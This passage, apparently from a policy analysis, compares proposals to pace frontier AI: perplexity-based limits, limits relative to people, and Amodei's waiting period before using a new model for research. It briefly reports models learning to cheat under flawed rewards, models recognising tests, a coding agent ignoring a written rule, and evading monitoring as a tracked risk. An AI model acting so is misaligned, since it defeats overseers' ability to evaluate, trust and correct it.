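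| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity of base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o1 and o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's graph similarly. He finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score would barely have slowed OpenAI over that period. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, which supports Pachocki's view that it matters now. The dispute is largely about which stage will produce the next big gains, which can't be determined from the record of recent years.

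Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit would slow progress by comparing open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity. Their capability rose 52 percent as fast as that of the best open models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held under a limit, gains that used to take a year would take about two years, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9 years based on the interval. Ivanov is unsure that this applies to the leading companies, which would put far more effort into later training if they couldn't advance through pretraining.

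Kaplan thinks that shift would be dangerous in itself. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model trained on a badly designed reward may learn to cheat. IT之家 also reports that in automated tests, Anthropic's larger models showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that such scores are hard to interpret because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

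Larsen and colleagues say that later training might be enough to turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit. They also worry that the industry would accumulate algorithms it can't use under the limit. A company that broke the limit, or a thief who stole the research, could then apply years of improvements at once, much as the United States could load spare warheads onto its missiles after New START. They would like to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well, which again raises the problem of monitoring ideas.

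They still support Pachocki's proposal, because delay is valuable unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good. Kaplan's evidence is a strong case against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki also asked for "other measurements", which he didn't name. Kaplan names three he would track: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The two companies therefore disagree less than the coverage of Kaplan's reply suggests.

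### Limits relative to people

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed the broader principle that there should be, in OpenAI's words, "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Their second principle is that a developer should pass each capability threshold only after showing that its safeguards are sufficient.

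They think perplexity, alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for the thresholds, and call it "our closest approximation of model IQ". The criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can tell what a model is doing and why.

The statement gives no number, and perplexity can't provide one without further work. Limiting a model's ability relative to people would require a human score on the same scale, and it is unclear what a person's score at predicting OpenAI's code would mean. The clause about human abilities is also hard to apply because the measured ability of people who work with AI assistants rises as the assistants improve, so the limit could rise along with the AI capabilities it is meant to restrain.

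Altman and Brockman accept that the standards will require judgement but do not say whose. They leave "society" to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. They also want standards that do not put cautious companies at a competitive disadvantage, a concern that became concrete when OpenAI itself paused in September.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same day, outlines a law with five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators like those Anthropic agreed to host in September. The other two principles are a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for the frontier as a whole.

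Under the proposed speed limit, Congress would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic has begun a shorter wait on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment.

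A day is the same length for every company, so this limit has no problem with units. It also doesn't age as a compute cap does. A waiting period slows development more as AI gets faster, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a developer can't start building a successor until it may use its newest model. The table gives the days from one generation to the next:

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
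|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 180 | 194 | 240 | 270 |
| Two months | 60 | 74 | 120 | 150 |
| Ten days | 10 | 24 | 70 | 100 |

If each generation takes six months, Anthropic's 14-day wait adds only 8 percent to that time. If AI could build its successor in ten days, a 90-day wait would make each generation take ten times as long. Even if the work took one day, the 90-day wait would limit developers to about four generations a year. In practice the delay would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait.

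The waiting period covers every way of improving a model, including reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so Kaplan's objection to loss limits doesn't apply to it. But it limits only how often a new generation can contribute to the next, not how large each step is, so four very large steps a year could still be too fast. The law would also have to define a new frontier model. A developer that improved one model a little every week could argue that the waiting period had never started, or that it had started long ago.

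While generations take months, a developer that secretly ignored a 90-day wait would gain a modest advantage of at most 90 days per generation, whereas a hidden training run under a low compute cap could put it years ahead. The temptation to cheat would grow as AI research sped up. At ten days per generation, a developer that cheated would move ten times as fast as its honest rivals, at the time when Amodei's law would matter most.

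Satellites and chip counts can't detect a company secretly using a model for research, so anyone checking would need access inside the company. Amodei's September essay would have embedded evaluators verify that companies keep their pacing commitments. They could look at records of who used a model and for what, although the companies have not yet given them everything an employee would see. Even good records are hard to judge because of the safety exemption. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful for building the next one, and under Anthropic's trial the company decides which kind of work it is doing. Tech Trenches compares the rule to the written instructions its author gives to coding agents, and one of those agents ignored a rule written in capitals.

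In the legal version, Congress would set the waiting period and could change it. thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that the required risk assessments would restrain a company determined to game them.

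Anthropic accepts a 14-day wait on its own, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants for everyone. This fits the five-developer example, in which developers lose by slowing alone but gain by slowing together. Because its wait is so short, Anthropic's trial gives little evidence of how a 90-day wait would work.

### Do the leaders gain from their own limits?

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay. Tech Trenches argues that the essay presented old news as leadership. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had delayed training a new base model by more than a month, and had listed the delay as a business risk. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines. An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy, so the essay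 may explain little of the rise.

The same prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay was real, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a company risks legal liability for making false statements to investors. But Mowshowitz notes that it also says Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors received a weaker promise than readers of the essays might have assumed.

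OpenAI's main interest is in where the first limit is set. Its graph includes an unreleased model that scores better than GPT-6.2. A limit beyond the models OpenAI already plans would not constrain it, which is the problem of depth again. Limits don't automatically favour the leaders, because a ceiling near today's best models would restrain OpenAI and Anthropic first and let others catch up.

The choice of measure may also reflect commercial interests. Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit than OpenAI's on raw per-token scores, so Anthropic would have had a reason to resist the proposal whatever the merits of Kaplan's arguments. Those arguments aren't weak, and he supported them with previously unpublished Anthropic data.

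### Rivals abroad

Amodei fears that authoritarian states would get ahead during a general pause. The same concern applies to his waiting period, because an American law would not bind Chinese developers. He wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while it seeks coordination with China.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the downside of a US slowdown would be smaller than many people expect. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, copy proven techniques and sometimes obtain stolen secrets, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

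ChinaTalk distinguishes restrictions on development from delays in releasing finished models. Delaying releases would probably preserve or even widen the American lead. Restricting compute, or the use of AI to automate research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Amodei's waiting period restricts research, so it would shrink the lead. A log-perplexity limit would too, and the lead would shrink further the longer the limit lasted. Chinese developers could keep improving until they reached the same score, and nothing in Pachocki's proposal would then stop them from going past it.

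The estimate depends on how much of China's progress comes from following American developers, which is hard to measure. Even so, it weakens the argument that an American limit is not worth having until China agrees to the same one. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead leaves more room to slow down than Amodei believes.

### Has anyone accepted a number?

By 5 December no developer or government appears to have accepted a numerical limit from any of these proposals. OpenAI had not offered one, and Pachocki set no first limit or start date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he also didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Larsen and colleagues would support a standard only if there is a reasonable third party to judge compliance.

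Companies have been more willing to publish scores than to accept limits. The day after Pachocki's post, Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) had found no public reply from another developer. Microsoft then published its score and promised to keep sharing its progress on a common test set. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December, although Mowshowitz had expected stock market rules to keep the company silent until 14 December. He offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures but did not suggest a numerical limit for either company.

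Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman wants to take the discussion to the signatories of the White House Accord, who have already promised to meet and set standards. Those meetings would include Google, Meta and xAI but not Microsoft, which is so far the only other company with a score on OpenAI's scale.
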